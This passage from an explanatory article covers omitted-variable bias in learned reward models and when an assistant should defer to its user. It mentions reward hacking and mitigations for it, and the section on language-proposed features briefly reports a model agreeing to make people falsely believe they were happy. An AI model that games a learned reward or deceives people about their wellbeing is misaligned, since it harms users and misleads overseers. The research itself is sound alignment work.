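Choices are weaker evidence of spread than ratings are. If people pick A over B 69% of the time, the means might differ by 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or by 1 with a combined standard deviation of 2. Comparisons with other options can help distinguish these cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* does not settle when its method estimates the distribution accurately.

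Having several people rate the same plan can help show whether a hidden variable belongs to the plan or the person, which can't be determined from a wide spread alone. If several users rate the plan far below the model's prediction, the plan probably has a feature that the model lacks. If only one user does and the others' ratings match the prediction, the model is more likely to be missing something about that user.

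The method can't detect a hidden variable that stayed constant during training, because a constant variable produces no spread. If every plan in the training data had disclosed the same amount, the assistant would have no warning before the first intrusive plan.

### Models with the same gap agree with each other

Training several reward models and checking whether they disagree can miss an omission, because the models can all make the same error. The standard deviation of the scores from such a group, called an ensemble, is a common measure of uncertainty. It shows how much the score depends on the sample of data and the random starting point of training.

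Suppose we train five copies of our assistant, each on its own 10,000 ratings. All five learn a weight of about 2.5 on time and score the intrusive plan at about +4, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. For any ensemble, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(V_k - V)^2 = (\bar V - V)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(V_k - \bar V)^2$$

K is the number of members, V_k is one member's score, V̄ is their average and V is the true value. The first part is the error the members share, which here is 12², or 144. Disagreement measures only the second part, which is about 0.004.

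The models in an ensemble can disagree about options unlike anything in their training data, which makes ensembles useful against some kinds of over-optimisation. The intrusive plan wouldn't cause such disagreement, however, because it is unusual only in its disclosure. About 8% of the training pairs are at least as far from the average in time and cost as this plan is.

An ensemble can reveal an omitted variable if some of its members include it. If one of the five copies had disclosure as an input, it would score the plan at -8 while the others scored it at +4, and the standard deviation would jump to 5.4. Changing the random seed can't have this effect because the members need different inputs, and someone has to think of the input that matters.

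*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models for language models:

- An ensemble of small networks that all read the same numerical summary of the text, produced by one frozen language model.
- An ensemble that instead fine-tunes the language model itself, with a separate set of small adjustments for each member.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much the reward changes.
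- A Bayesian calculation that gives a posterior over the weights of a final linear layer.

The small networks in the first method share a summary, so their predictions can't differ over information that the summary has lost. The other methods vary in how much of the model they can change, but they all depend on what is in the text of the prompt and answer.

The researchers trained the models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 examples and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They counted a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two answers' rewards didn't overlap, then scored each method for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The Bayesian linear layer came first in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods with a frozen language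 model did much better when that model had already been tuned to predict preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

These tests help in choosing a method when data is scarce, which is the problem *RewardUQ* sets out to address, but they can't show whether a method detects omissions. A model is calibrated if, for example, people prefer the first answer in 80% of the cases where it predicts an 80% chance that they will. The assistant's probit model is calibrated in this sense on plans like those in training, even though it gives the intrusive plan a 92% chance of approval. *RewardUQ* also leaves out models that predict a mean and a variance, which it says include distributional preference learning and the models in several studies from 2024 and 2025. Some of those studies use the variance to penalise or filter out uncertain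 rewards, but the *RewardUQ* comparison can't show how well that works.

### Using uncertainty as a limit on error

Some methods go further and assume that uncertainty limits how wrong a reward can be. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this assumption openly:

$$E\big[\,|\hat R - R^*|\,\big] \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

Here R̂ is the learned reward and R* is the true reward. The function f increases with both σ_m, the disagreement within an ensemble, and σ_h, the disagreement among human raters. If the assumption holds, a system can avoid large errors by not choosing options with high uncertainty.

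An omitted feature makes the assumption either false or useless. For the intrusive plan, the error is 12 but the ensemble hardly disagrees, and the raters needn't disagree either if they all dislike disclosure equally. If a plan matches its alternative in time and cost but discloses four more units of data, every member of the ensemble scores it at 0, though its true value is -12. The inequality then holds only if f is at least 12 when both kinds of disagreement are zero. Since f rises with both, it must be at least 12 for every plan, including those that the assistant judges correctly.

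Singha uses the two measures to discount the value estimate μ of each action:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h)}$$

The constants λ, a and b set the strength of the discount. With the paper's settings of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and a disagreement of 1 among the raters, our assistant's score for the intrusive plan falls from +4 to +1.9, which still beats an alternative worth 0. Singha proves that the discount never turns a positive score negative. The paper presents this as an advantage because it keeps learning stable, but it also means that the discount alone can't make the assistant choose the alternative, however great the uncertainty.

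The paper's main experiments use a grid with "traps", squares that have a high observed reward but are bad for the true objective. The discount greatly reduces visits to them. But one of the three simulated raters is five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the experimenter built in the link between uncertainty and error that the method needs. Singha acknowledges that an ensemble can reach "spurious agreement" about a misleading reward and relies on the raters' disagreement to catch it. That may work when people are confused about an option, but it won't when they all understand the option and the model lacks the feature they are judging it by.

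The table lists the kinds of omission each test can and can't find. Sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unnamed feature would have to be to change a decision, can help with some of the omissions in the last column.

| Test | Omission it can find | Omission it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring weights and noise together (Bobu and colleagues) | A feature that makes people's input look random to the model | A feature that a recorded one closely tracks, or whose effects a flexible model can explain in another way |
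| Rating the same pair twice | A feature that varies between plans that look alike to the model | A feature that the recorded ones predict almost exactly |
| Variance across demonstrations (Merker and colleagues) | A listed feature that people care about but didn't control | A feature that nobody listed, or that a language model removed from the list |
| Spread of inferred values (*Distributional Preference Learning*) | An unrecorded difference between people, situations or options | Anything that stayed the same throughout training |
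| Disagreement within an ensemble | A feature that some members record and others don't | A feature that every member lacks |

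## Bounding the influence of features nobody has named

If the tests find no sign of a missing feature, an evaluator can still ask how strong an unmeasured feature would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. It works in the opposite direction from the experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who set the strength of a known confounder and measured the damage. Sensitivity analysis can't show whether an unmeasured feature that strong exists, but it gives people a specific question to debate, such as whether any omitted feature could explain a tenth of the variation in the user's ratings.

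### Measuring strength without naming the feature

The earlier formula for the bias multiplies the omitted feature's weight by its slope on the included one. Both numbers depend on the omitted feature's units, and nobody can choose units for a feature they haven't thought of. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) solves this by rewriting the bias in terms of partial R².

The R² of a regression is the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains. Partial R² is the share of the leftover variation that one more variable would explain:

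$$R^2_y = \frac{R^2_{\text{with } z} - R^2_{\text{without } z}}{1 - R^2_{\text{without } z}}$$

In the running example, time and cost explain 48.3% of the variance in the ratings, and adding disclosure raises this to 93.3%. Disclosure therefore explains 0.45/0.517, or 87.1%, of what was left. We also need R²ₓ, the share of the variation in time saved that disclosure explains once cost is known. Cost is unrelated to both, so this is the square of their correlation, or 0.25. The size of the bias is

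$$|\text{bias}| = \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{df} \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2_y\,R^2_x}{1-R^2_x}}$$

where df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of ratings. After 10,000 ratings the standard error is 0.0278, so the first two terms give 2.78. The last is √(0.871 × 0.25/0.75), or 0.539, and the product is 1.5, which is the known bias in the weight on time.

The formula gives the size of the bias but not its direction, so evaluators usually assume the direction that would weaken their conclusion. It also covers several omitted features acting together, because we can add up their contributions to the ratings and treat the sum as a single variable. The result is an upper limit on the bias, even if some features affect the ratings nonlinearly.

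### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett condense this into one number, the robustness value. It is the partial R² that an omitted feature would need with both the outcome and the included feature to bring the estimated weight to zero:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}}$$

Here t is the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. For a t-statistic of 10 with 10,000 degrees of freedom, f is 0.1 and the robustness value is 9.5%. An omitted feature that explained 9.5% of the leftover variation in both the ratings and the included feature would be just enough to reduce the weight to zero. A feature that explained all the leftover variation in the ratings would need to explain only 1% of the leftover variation in the included feature to do the same.

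A t-statistic grows with the amount of data, whereas f depends on how much of the outcome the included feature explains. The table compares the assistant's weight on time with a weight whose t-statistic is always 10, a value most researchers would call overwhelming.

| Degrees of freedom | Robustness value when t is 10 | t-statistic of the assistant's weight on time | Robustness value of that weight |
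|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 9 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 90 | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 898 | 58% |

A hundred times as much data makes the t-statistic of the assistant's weight ten times as large, but it doesn't make the weight more robust to omitted features. In a very large dataset, a weight can be highly significant even if an almost negligible omitted feature could account for all of it.

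*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the method to data in which whole groups receive the same treatment. A similar extension might work for a feature that differs between users but stays the same across each user's ratings.

### Benchmarks from known features

Whether 9.5% is a lot depends on what else people care about. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate how to judge this with a survey from Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes towards peace. The estimated effect of injury has a t-statistic of 4.18 and a robustness value of 13.9%. They argue that gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village, since the attackers targeted women for sexual violence. An omitted variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the leftover variation in attitudes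 and 1% of the leftover variation in injury. It would lower the estimate to 77% of its original size, and a variable three times as strong as gender would lower it to 32%.

The comparison needs care because the omission also distorts the apparent strength of recorded variables. In one of Cinelli and Hazlett's simulations, the true effect is zero and the omitted variable is exactly as strong as a recorded one. Using the recorded variable's apparent strength for the omitted one gives an adjusted effect of 0.31, while their corrected bound gives zero.

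Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, starts from how far an estimate moves when the researcher adds known controls. A small movement is reassuring only if the controls explain much of the outcome, so Oster scales it by the rise in R². The researcher then supplies two numbers. The first is how strongly the omitted variables are related to the included one, compared with the known controls, and Oster suggests equality as an upper limit. The second is the R² that a complete model would reach, for which she suggests 1.3 times the R² with known controls, because at least 90% of a sample of randomized results would survive at that value. In a test on wage data with a known true effect, Oster's bounds contained the effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for ordinary confidence intervals.

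Cinelli and Hazlett object that Oster's measure of relative strength mixes a variable's relation to the included feature with its relation to the outcome, so "equal" strength may not mean what a researcher thinks it does. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) describes Oster's approach as widely used in economics and lists several other papers on its limitations.

Both methods would mislead an evaluator who used cost as the benchmark for our assistant. Cost is unrelated to time, and an omitted feature that was also unrelated to time would cause no bias. Adding cost to the regression doesn't change the weight on time, so Oster's adjusted estimate stays at 2.5. The factor of 1.3 would put the complete model's R² at 63%, but disclosure raises it to 93%.

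### A rule for acting alone

An evaluator could use these bounds to let the assistant act alone only if no omitted feature of plausible strength would reverse its decision. This rule is a proposal, since no published work appears to use the robustness value in preference learning. The closest study, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), varies the assumed model of human behaviour instead of the strength of an omitted feature. Its worst-case result resembles Skalse and Abate's, but in its experiments the learned reward improved consistently as the assumed model became more accurate.

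The obvious version of the rule, which checks the weights, fails on the intrusive plan because it assumes that both options have the same amount of the omitted feature. The plan saves two units of time and costs one, so its score stays positive unless the weight on time falls below 0.5. That would take a bias of 2, but disclosure causes a bias of only 1.5. The assistant would therefore pass the check and go ahead with a plan worth -8.

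The evaluator therefore has to bound everything the score leaves out. Earlier we split disclosure into a part that time predicts and a remainder, r, which contributes -3r to the plan's true value. For any omitted feature, the size of this hidden contribution is

$$|\text{hidden value}| = k\, s\, \sqrt{R^2_y}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the model's prediction errors, which is 2.78 for the assistant. k is how many training standard deviations the plan's remainder lies from its average. R²ₓ drops out because a biased weight does no harm on plans that follow the training pattern, and k measures how far a plan departs from that pattern. For the intrusive plan, k is 4.62 and the hidden value is 4.62 × 2.78 × 0.933, or 12, which is the whole error in the plan's score.

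Under this version, the assistant acts alone only if its score is further from zero than the largest plausible hidden value. Known features can serve as benchmarks for R²_y. The repeated ratings described earlier give it a ceiling of 87%, since the user's own noise makes up the other 13% of the error variance. In the table, k can be as high as 3, which covers 99.7% of training pairs if the features are normally distributed. The last column shows how many ordinary choices the assistant could make without asking.

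| Assumed contribution of the omitted feature to the variance of ratings | Share of leftover variation | Largest hidden value | Intrusive plan (score +4) | Ordinary choices made alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as cost | 13% | 3.0 | Act | 27% |
| Twice that of cost | 26% | 4.2 | Ask | 12% |
| Same as time appears to make | 81% | 7.5 | Ask | 0.5% |
| Everything except the user's noise | 87% | 7.8 | Ask | 0.4% |

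The rule's advantage is that its effect doesn't fade as ratings accumulate. After 10,000 ratings, the assistant's incentive to defer, D, is practically zero even if it thinks the user never errs, but under the rule it still asks in the last three rows. The drawback is that it asks a great many questions. If the evaluator used the strongest known feature as the benchmark, the assistant would ask about nearly everything, but using cost instead would let the intrusive plan through.

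### Similar rules for choosing treatments

The published methods closest to this rule come from work on medical decisions. A model learns from records which treatment suits which patient, but doctors may have chosen treatments partly because of something the records omit, such as a patient's way of life. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) calculates a range of possible treatment effects for each patient, given a limit on the hidden factor's influence. The limit is the largest ratio by which the true odds of receiving the treatment may differ from the odds the records imply. If the records suggest an even chance and the limit is 2, the true chance can lie anywhere from one third to two thirds. When the range of effects includes zero, the model can leave the decision to an expert. Data on more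 patients of the same kind makes the ends of the range more precise, but doesn't reduce the range to a single value.

Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, use this rule as a baseline and show that it can be improved, because it doesn't account for the expert's skill. An uncertain model may still do better than a poor doctor, so their method compares the model's worst-case loss with the results of the expert's past decisions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that individual results are noisy. Their method instead makes deferral more likely when the ranges of possible outcomes for the two treatments overlap more. Our proposed rule shares the baseline's weakness, because it doesn't account for the user's mistakes or the time that questions take.

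Ghoummaid and Shalit note that researchers typically set the limit on hidden influence by comparison with recorded factors, but can also tune it to produce a desired rate of deferral. A developer whose assistant asks too often would be tempted to tune the limit this way. That would make the assistant more convenient, but it would provide no evidence that strong omitted features are implausible.

### Where the bounds stop helping

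These formulas apply to linear regression on ratings. In choice models, omitting a feature shrinks the estimated weights even if that feature is uncorrelated with the others. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) measures this shrinkage in language models that judge pairs of answers and often favour whichever comes first. Showing every pair equally often in both orders makes position unrelated to quality, but the estimated weight on quality still shrinks if the choice model omits position. For a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, the weight falls to about 36% of its true value when the answers are close in quality. Measurements on 15 real judges closely matched the predicted shrinkage. A small R²ₓ therefore doesn't prove that weights estimated from choices are accurate.

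In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues derive bounds for a broad class of averages calculated from non-linear models. These bounds apply to average effects over many cases, but the assistant needs a verdict on one plan.

No formula can supply the benchmarks. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says that judging whether a problematic violation is plausible is one of the hardest parts of sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a safe threshold for the robustness value, and warn that comparing an omitted variable with a weak known one makes a result look sturdier than it is. In neural reward models, even known features must be measured before they can serve as benchmarks. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds named features to a text-only model and records how much better it separates preferred answers from rejected ones. That improvement could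 help rank possible benchmarks, but it isn't a partial R², so it can't go straight into the formula.

A feature may also matter only after deployment. If disclosure had never varied in training, its spread there would be zero, and no value of k could describe a plan that discloses three units more. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they apply a trial's results to a new population. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) handles it with two partial R² values, one for how much of the variation in treatment effect an unmeasured trait explains and one for how much of the selection it explains. An evaluator of our assistant would likewise have to judge how far new plans might differ from the training plans. That judgement has to rest on information from outside the ratings, such as knowing that the assistant will soon book with companies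 its user has never dealt with.

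## Enlarging the set of hypotheses, and when that produces caution

A developer who suspects an omission can give the value model more hypotheses by adding a feature by name, letting people or language models propose features, replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function, or starting from very broad priors. Each method can add the correct hypothesis to the set the model considers. Whether the system also becomes cautious depends on what the data leave uncertain and on how the system acts on that uncertainty.

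### Adding a feature by name

If our assistant's developer adds disclosure to the model and records it for every training plan, the fit recovers all three weights and scores the intrusive plan at -8. But it is hard to know what to add, and the developer also has to find out what each old plan disclosed or collect new ratings. Adding a few features that turn out not to matter is a smaller problem, since surplus features did no lasting harm in the simulations by Milli and colleagues.

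A rough measure of the missing feature removes only part of the bias. Suppose the developer estimates disclosure by counting the fields in each booking form, and the count contains as much random error as information. The learned weights would be 1.86 for time and -1.29 for disclosure. If the count were accurate for the intrusive plan, the assistant would score that plan at -1.1 and still refuse it, but only narrowly. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, show in general that adjusting for an unreliable measure of a variable leaves some of the bias from that variable in place.

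### When one more feature makes a weight worse

Kevin Clarke, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that adding a feature people care about can move the other weights further from the truth when other relevant features are still missing. The biases from two omitted features can partly cancel, and adding one of the features removes its bias but leaves the other's. *Return of the Phantom Menace* (Clarke, 2009) extends the argument to the family of models that includes logit and probit.

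Suppose our assistant's training plans differ from those in the main example, and the model omits two features. Quick plans disclose slightly less data, so omitting disclosure raises the learned weight on time by 0.6. They are also harder to cancel, which the user dislikes, so omitting that difficulty lowers the weight by 0.5. Assume also that disclosure and difficulty of cancelling are unrelated once we account for time saved. The table shows what the assistant learns and how it scores a plan that saves one unit of time for 1.5 units of money and changes nothing else.

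| Features added to time and cost | Learned weight on time | Score of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | -0.4 |
| Difficulty of cancelling | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | -1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | -0.5 |

When both features are missing, the weight is nearly right. Adding the difficulty of cancelling moves the weight to 1.6, and the assistant accepts a plan that the user would reject.

The result can be even worse when the omitted features are independent of each other and both influence the included one, a case that Steiner and Kim study. Adding one of them then multiplies the bias from the other by 1/(1 - ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the added variable and the included one. If difficulty of cancelling has a correlation of 0.5 with time saved, adding it increases the remaining bias from 0.6 to 0.8, and the weight on time reaches 1.8. This happens because, among plans that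 are equally easy to cancel, time saved varies less and disclosure accounts for a larger share of that variation.

This amplification can raise the total bias even when the two biases have the same sign. At a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier is 5.3, and adding a variable increases the total bias if the bias from the variable still omitted is at least about a quarter as large as the bias from the added variable. Steiner and Kim find that the most dangerous variables to add are those that strongly predict the included feature but have little effect on the outcome.

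Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2016), in *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment*, report that the conditions for this kind of harm are not rare in real data. They also find that sensitivity analysis can't justify adding a variable, so a developer can't use the robustness value from the previous section to decide which feature to add first.

Clarke's argument is about the accuracy of one weight, but a value model also has to score whole plans. Suppose that time, disclosure and difficulty of cancelling vary independently in new plans, each with variance 1. Adding difficulty of cancelling to the model would make the weight on time less accurate, but it would cut the average squared error in a plan's value from 10.01 to 9.36 because the model would no longer omit something the user cares about. The addition does harm mainly when the assistant compares plans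 that differ in time but not in the newly added features.

An added feature can also make estimates more precise, as Vance and Ritter (2012) point out in *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables. A Comment*, their reply to Clarke. Clarke (2012), in *More Phantom Than Menace*, answers that such gains are unlikely in practice. In our main example, recording disclosure cuts the standard error of the weight on time from 0.028 to 0.012. The gain is this large because disclosure explains most of the variation that time and cost leave unexplained.

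Adding some features can create bias where there was none. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses causal diagrams to identify them. One kind is a common effect of the included feature and an omitted one. Suppose the user values both speed and discretion, the two are unrelated, and the assistant records only speed. Its weight on speed is then correct. The developer adds each company's star rating, which rises with both speed and discretion. Among companies with the same number of stars, the faster ones tend to be less discreet, so the weight on speed falls. Suppose the star rating is the sum of speed, discretion and random error, all with equal variance, and the user gives speed and discretion a weight of 1 each. The weight on speed then drops to 0.5 and stars get a weight of 0.5, so a company could raise its score by buying reviews.

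Cinelli and colleagues also warn against adding effects of the outcome, such as how pleased the user sounded afterwards, and variables through which the included feature affects the outcome. A developer can use their criterion to identify which features are safe to add, but only if the developer already knows roughly what causes what.

### Features that people and language models propose

A person can teach a robot a feature that its designer left out. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) describes a robot that asks for a new kind of input when it can't explain a correction. The person guides the robot from situations where the missing feature is strong to ones where it is absent. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its reward function. A user of our assistant could do the equivalent by arranging sample plans from most to least intrusive.

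In experiments with a robot arm and in a simulated user study, this method needed less data and generalised better than a deep network that learned the whole reward from raw states. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a version in which people teach all the features before demonstrating the task. Both versions need a person who knows what the robot is missing, and teaching takes effort.

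Language is often an easier way to supply a feature. A veto alone doesn't show what is wrong with the intrusive plan, but if the user adds "don't send them my passport", the objection names the missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that uses such comments to edit a robot's list of features. It applies three operations in order:

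1. Add. A language model judges whether the existing features cover the comment. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to measure it.
2. Generalise. The language model looks for a broader intention behind the comment and widens features to match. A rule about laptops can become a rule about all electronics.
3. Mask. The language model checks each feature and removes those it considers irrelevant.

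The robot then fits weights to demonstrations. In one set of tests, a simulated robot crossed a small grid, and the faults in its list of features varied between tests. The table gives the average reward on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best.

| Method | A feature is missing | A feature is too narrow | A feature is irrelevant | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
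| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model for a new list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In longer tests with a simulated robot arm, the objects changed between corrections. FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two comments and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they collected spurious features. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX higher on task performance (p = 0.035) and on understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) than the method that only adds features.

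These results show that a language model can turn an objection into a usable feature. They are weaker evidence about unusual values, because the experimenters chose widely shared preferences in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model would predict more accurately what people in general want, but it might still fail to predict what matters to a particular user.

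FLEX also needs someone to notice the problem. Its participants saw the robot's planned movement next to the desired one. Our user sees only that a plan saves two units of time and costs one. Because FLEX plans with a single estimate of the weights, a new feature can change which plan the robot chooses but doesn't make the robot uncertain.

A developer could ask a language model for missing features before anything goes wrong. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) calls this direction promising but says that it is hard to turn a model's knowledge of human values into an objective. For example, she asked a model whether it would make people believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It refused when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but agreed when she asked only for a yes or no. A list of features from such a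 model might also depend on how the developer words the request.

### Flexible functions

A neural network can represent effects that a weighted sum can't. Dragan describes features, such as persuasion, that are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. If the training data contain only small amounts, a weighted sum learns that more is better. A network could represent the turning point but couldn't locate it from those data. Dragan therefore recommends keeping a full distribution over reward functions instead of a single best estimate. She thinks this helps with spurious correlations, though not with feedback that is systematically biased.

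Such a distribution is hard to compute for a large model. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) train a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the long-run value of each action, and correlations between actions. From these they compute a posterior over rewards. The method can learn from the raw pixels of video games, where it performed nearly as well as a strong method that produces only a single estimate.

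How a system approximates its posterior can determine whether it is cautious at all. Bajgar and colleagues compared their method with an older one, AVRIL, on 100 small random grids. Their method's 90% intervals contained a square's true reward about 90% of the time, as they should, but AVRIL's did so only 52% of the time. Both methods could give every square its own reward, so AVRIL's overconfidence came from its approximation and not from a missing hypothesis.

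The new method also needs training data from unfamiliar situations, or developers can't rely on the network to report high uncertainty there. Bajgar and colleagues note that training shapes the posterior only where there are data, so they recommend including situations that the expert never visited.

Flexibility also makes an omission harder to detect with the tests described earlier, and it can't make up for information that a plan's description leaves out.

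### Broad priors and the conditions for caution

We can now work out when an extra hypothesis makes our assistant cautious. Suppose every training plan disclosed the same amount of data, so the assistant learned the right weights for time and cost but nothing about disclosure. The developer adds a weight w for disclosure, with a normal prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The intrusive plan's value is then

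$$U = 2 - 1 + 3w$$

The assistant values the plan at +1, with a standard deviation of 3 × 3 = 9. For a rational user and a normally distributed belief with mean μ (here positive) and standard deviation σ, the incentive to defer is

$$D = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the cumulative probability. This gives 9 × 0.396 - 1 × 0.456, or about 3.1. The same assistant without the extra weight would be certain that the plan was worth +1, and its D would be 0.

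The extra hypothesis helps only because its prior is broad. The table repeats the calculation for narrower priors. The fourth column assumes that the user's judgement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Prior standard deviation of the disclosure weight | Probability that the plan is worse than the alternative | D, rational user | D, user's noise 1 | Mean value minus two standard deviations |
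|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.00003 | -0.15 | +0.4 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 0.06 | -0.05 | -0.8 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.76 | 0.70 | -5 |
| 3 | 46% | 3.1 | 3.1 | -17 |

With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the true weight of -3 is in the hypothesis space but lies 30 standard deviations from the prior mean. The assistant has almost no reason to ask a rational user, and will choose not to ask a user who makes mistakes. Developers often use narrow priors centred on zero to prevent overfitting, so a newly added feature could easily start with a prior like this.

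A broad prior also gives some protection against biased weights. If the assistant had learned the inflated weight of 2.5 on time, it would value the plan at +4 with the same standard deviation of 9, and D would still be 1.9.

However, uncertainty doesn't make the assistant more cautious if it can't ask and simply picks the plan with the higher mean. The mean is +1 in every row of the table, so the assistant goes ahead each time. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) likewise notes that maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as maximising the reward given by their mean.

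Bajgar and colleagues demonstrate this with one posterior and two decision rules. Their simulated robot is given the reward of every square in a small grid except one. The prior for that square's reward has a mean of -1 and a standard deviation of 10, and one demonstration doesn't settle whether the square is good or bad. The expected return is 8.0 for cutting through the square and 5.2 for going round it, so a robot that maximises the mean cuts through. If the robot instead subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of cutting through falls to 2.7, so it goes round.

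If a system must act on the mean, its developer can change the prior's centre instead. Any prior mean below -1/3 for disclosure would make our assistant refuse the intrusive plan, however narrow the prior. A language model could help choose the centre, because most people dislike disclosing personal data and a model can predict that without any ratings from this user. But changing the centre protects the user only if the developer has thought of the feature and guessed the right sign.

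### What broad priors cost

A broad prior makes the assistant wary of anything unfamiliar, harmful or not. Suppose the developer adds many features, each with a prior standard deviation of 3. A new plan is worth +1 and differs from the training plans by one unit in each of nine trivial features, such as the layout of its confirmation email. The combined standard deviation is √(9 × 3²) = 9, so the plan has the same D as the intrusive one. Each feature added for safety can therefore make the assistant ask more questions about things that don't matter.

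Choosing the width also requires knowing roughly how large people's values can be. Bajgar and colleagues set the initial standard deviation of the reward to 50 for a moon-landing game and 1 for a driving game, roughly matching the size of the rewards. Nobody has such a guide for a value that the designer overlooked. If our developer based the prior on the largest known weight, which is 1, D would be 0.76. That is enough to make the assistant ask, but the prior would give the true weight of -3 little probability.

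Acting cautiously without asking also lowers the average return. On the random grids, Bajgar and colleagues compared robots that maximised the mean return with robots that maximised the average return in the worst tenth of cases. They scaled returns so that random behaviour earns 0 and the best behaviour under the true reward earns 100. With their method, the cautious rule lowered the average return across plausible rewards from 106 to 90 and barely raised the return in the worst tenth of cases, from 49.0 to 49.7. With a slower but more exact way of computing the posterior, caution lowered the average by less and raised the return in the worst cases from 59.9 to 62.1. They suggest that the faster method is less accurate about the extremes of the posterior, which a cautious rule depends on.

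### Treating a designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* is the main example of an enlarged hypothesis space that does produce caution. As described earlier, the robot treats the designer's reward function, called the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose the proxy because it led to good behaviour in the training world. If w* is the set of true weights and w̃ is the proxy, the probability that the designer chooses w̃ is

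$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}{\beta}\right)$$

Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals the robot would produce in the training world if it followed the proxy, and β is the designer's noise level (the paper uses 1/β). The robot combines this probability with a prior over w* to get a posterior.

If the training world contains no lava, the total for lava in φ̃ is zero whatever proxy the designer writes. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on the probability of any proxy. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about the lava weight from the designer's choice, and its posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. A robot that took the proxy literally would take the missing penalty to mean that lava is harmless.

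The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training. If two sensors both recognise the target correctly, the designer's proxy doesn't show which sensor's output the designer cares about, so the robot keeps both possibilities open.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this uncertainty to produce avoidance. They sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Suppose our assistant draws 20 weights for disclosure from its prior. With a prior standard deviation of 3, the lowest weight would average about -5.6. The intrusive plan would then score about -16, and the assistant would keep the alternative. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the plan's worst score would be about +0.4 and the assistant would go ahead, so even a worst-case rule needs a broad prior to produce caution.

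### The terrain experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grids of dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. They compared how often the robot entered lava when it used their method and when it followed the proxy literally.

In the two simpler versions, the robot had indicators for each type of terrain. The first tested whether it would cross lava that the designer had never mentioned. In the second, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A literal robot could therefore head for the lava. The new method greatly reduced both failures, and in the second version the robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

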